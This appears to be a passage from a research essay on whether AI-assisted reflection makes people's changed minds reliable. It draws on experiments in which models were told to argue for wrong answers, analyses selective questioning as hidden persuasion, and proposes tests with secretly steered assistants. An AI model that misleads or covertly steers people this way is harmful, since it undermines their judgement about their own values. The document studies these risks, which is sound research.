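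The objection is right about how often people will be misled. If an assistant is right in 98 percent of disagreements, then 98 percent of changes of mind will be toward the right answer even if *a* and *b* are equal. But that figure comes entirely from the assistant's reliability, so the person has in effect deferred to the assistant, even if the conversation felt like weighing the reasons.

Ordinary mistakes may also persuade people more or less often than assigned ones. Jones and colleagues note that advisers might be more persuasive when they can choose their own position or when their errors are inadvertent. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a wrong answer it had been assigned, which lowered *b*. A model that has made the mistake itself may be less likely to correct it during the conversation. But an ordinary assistant can admit that it is unsure, which the models in the experiments were told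 not to do.

People also have trouble telling mistakes from deception. In Experiment 1, one group's adviser argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. At the end, they rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The average ratings were almost the same, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. Someone whose shopping assistant is steering them toward a particular product might likewise attribute its bad advice to error and keep trusting its motives.

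### Values have no answer key

A more serious objection is that a preference about a father's care is very different from a puzzle about a canoe. Jones and colleagues say it isn't clear how well their results would extend to politics and ethics, where people's views can be part of their identity.

People may well be harder to persuade on such questions. The reasoning experiments produced much larger changes than most studies of AI persuasion, which typically find shifts of 5 to 15 points. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may defer more readily on factual questions and care less about the answers. But a changed mind isn't better evidence that the assistant was right just because people are harder to persuade. If 10 percent of people change their minds when the assistant is right and 10 percent do when it is wrong, the ratio of the two rates is 1, the same as if both were 80 percent.

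For AI-assisted reflection, it matters whether people can tell good arguments about their values from bad ones. In the reasoning experiments, the truth advantage came mainly from confident people who were right, probably because many of them understood the question well enough to find the flaw in a false argument. Maya can also check an argument against what she knows, such as how she felt when her father last spent a week away. If that knowledge protects her in the same way, the truth advantage could be larger for people's own values than for physics. But she may also be confident because her family has always done things a certain way, and that would make her resist good and bad arguments alike. None of these experiments measured which kind of confidence is more common.

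Irving and Askell raise the possibility that skill at judging arguments carries over from one subject to another even when expertise doesn't. One result from the reasoning experiments fits this idea. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire, but people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. However, the analysis combined arguments for right and wrong answers, so people who enjoy effortful thinking may have rejected more of both, which would lower *a* and *b* without necessarily changing the ratio.

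The right answer may also differ from person to person. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to persist even at reflective equilibrium, so Maya and her brother could each reflect perfectly and still disagree about their father. The *q* in the formula would then have to refer to what is right for a particular person, which would be even harder for a developer to measure.

### Reflection can help without persuading

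Reflection can also be useful when nobody is trying to change anyone's mind. Maya may discover that she has been relying on an outdated price, or that her real fear is that her father will feel abandoned. She could keep her original plan and still understand her reasons better. The neutral partner in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* is designed to help in this way.

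The formula leaves out such benefits, and the experiments can't rule them out because they tested assistants that argued for a side. But a feeling of clarity is poor evidence that someone has benefited. In Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues, people's confidence rose sharply in the final conversation while their accuracy fell slightly. Better evidence would be that Maya can state the strongest reason against her decision, or that she still stands by her decision a month later without the assistant's help.

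Clarifying is also hard to separate from persuading. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by AI systems, warns that there may be "no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion", and gives the selective use of facts as an example. Questions can be selective in the same way. An assistant that asks Maya about the burdens of caring for her father, but never about the drawbacks of moving him, can push her toward the care home without making any claims. Researchers therefore need to test supposedly neutral assistants for persuasion too.

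### Which safeguards make a changed mind more reliable

A safeguard can help by making the assistant right more often, which raises *q*, or by making people more responsive to right answers than to wrong ones, which raises *a*/*b*.

**Accuracy instructions** mainly lower *b*, as the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues showed. They may also raise *q*, since GPT-4o sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote. But they would do little about mistakes the model can't recognise, and the model can still mislead people with true statements. For someone like Maya, which facts the model selects may matter more than whether they are accurate.

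Feedback about whether an adviser was right teaches people how much to rely on it. Jones and colleagues tested this in Experiment 3. In the final conversation, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer to a participant who was confident of the right one. Participants who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation followed the adviser 67 percent of the time if it had always been right before, and 21 percent if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. In Experiment 2, which also gave no feedback, people were less sure of their answers, and advisers persuaded about 90 percent of them whether their records were perfect or terrible.

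Feedback therefore helps people avoid unreliable advisers, but it may also make them more likely to accept a reliable adviser's occasional mistakes. The 67 percent who followed the previously reliable adviser gave up a correct answer to do so. People seem to have learned which adviser to trust rather than how to judge its arguments. Feedback had a similar effect when the adviser named an answer without giving reasons.

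People also get little feedback on the questions where reflection matters most. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may come late and have many causes, and that some historical, interpersonal and political questions never get a clear answer. Maya, for example, will never learn whether her father would have fared better at home than in the care home.

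**Opposed advisers** can raise *a*/*b* by giving people objections they wouldn't have thought of. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right 84 percent of the time. If they were equally accurate whichever side a given assistant took, *a* would be 0.84 and *b* 0.16, a ratio of about 5. In Carro and colleagues' debates, which had no verified quotations, accuracy was 59 percent, and on the same assumption the ratio would be only about 1.4. These figures are only a rough guide, because the judges were choosing between two answers rather than giving up one they already held.

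Debates about preferences can include claims the person can check. Irving and Askell imagine two systems debating whether someone should holiday in Alaska or Bali. One objects that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the person prefers being too hot to being too cold. The person can judge that reply from experience. When one debater says that a passport won't arrive in time, the other mentions a faster service, which the person can look up. Other claims are harder to check, such as what Maya would regret in ten years, and a debate about them may only produce confident predictions that conflict.

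**Recording one's confidence first** doesn't seem to offer much protection by itself. Everyone in the reasoning experiments did so, and the models still persuaded most of them. Nobody tested a group that skipped this step, so it may have helped a little. A written record keeps people from forgetting what they used to think and lets them find their row in the table. The row with a truth advantage is for initial confidence of at least 90 percent, and only 21 percent of initial answers in the reasoning experiments reached that level.

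With a record, Maya can also test her new view by starting another conversation and having the assistant argue for the opposite answer. If she changes her mind again, her first change of mind was weak evidence. If she keeps her view, the evidence is somewhat better, though she may just be tired of the question or attached to her latest answer.

### Testing a reflection procedure in both directions

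Developers could test a reflection procedure before people rely on it for questions of value. The test would use questions with known answers but otherwise follow the procedure as closely as possible:

1. Participants answer a question and rate their confidence.
2. A random draw assigns them to one of four groups. In two of them, the assistant follows the reflection procedure while secretly steering toward the right or the wrong answer. In the third, it follows the procedure without steering. The fourth group spends the same time thinking alone.
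3. Participants answer again, and once more a few weeks later.
4. The researchers estimate *a* and *b* at each level of confidence, using only people who initially disagreed with the answer the assistant was steering toward.

The group without steering would show whether the procedure helps in ordinary use and how persuasive the assistant's own mistakes are. The groups with steering would show how much protection people have if the assistant is wrong or has another goal. By a standard calculation, the researchers would need about 290 disagreements in each direction to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 80 and 70 percent. Experiment 1 by Jones and colleagues had only 120 final conversations in total.

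Irving and Askell explain that such a test can mislead unless the false answers are plausible and the assistant knows more than the participants and is good at defending falsehoods. Otherwise the procedure may look safe only because the assistant is a poor liar, as several models were in Google's Web of Lies test. They worry most that a method that doesn't work will pass the experiments. They also suggest that comparisons between methods may hold up better over time than absolute scores, so knowing that one reflection procedure has a higher ratio than another could be more useful than knowing either ratio.

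Researchers can partly check people's answers to some questions of value. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which economists sent about 5,000 résumés to employers and found that otherwise identical applications got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could test whether talking with an assistant makes people's choices depend less on the name, and whether an assistant defending the bias can make them depend on it more.

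A procedure that passes these tests might still fail on questions like Maya's. People might detect a false claim about physics because it contradicts something they know, but have nothing similar to rely on when an argument misrepresents what they care about. Failing the tests would be more informative but still inconclusive, because people may know their own values better than they know physics.

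Researchers could get more direct evidence by randomly choosing which side an assistant argues on a question of value, using hypothetical decisions so that nobody acts on the result. Suppose that, among people who lean toward home care, 90 percent favour it after an assistant argues for it, but only 35 percent do after an assistant argues against it. The assistant's side must then determine the answer for at least 55 percent of them. If each person has one right answer, everyone in that 55 percent would get it wrong under one of the two assignments. Assigning sides by coin toss would therefore leave at least 27 percent of the group with the wrong answer, though nobody would know which people they were.

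A small gap would be harder to interpret. It could mean that people judged both arguments well, that they ignored the assistant, or that the procedure pushed everyone toward the same answer whichever side the assistant took.
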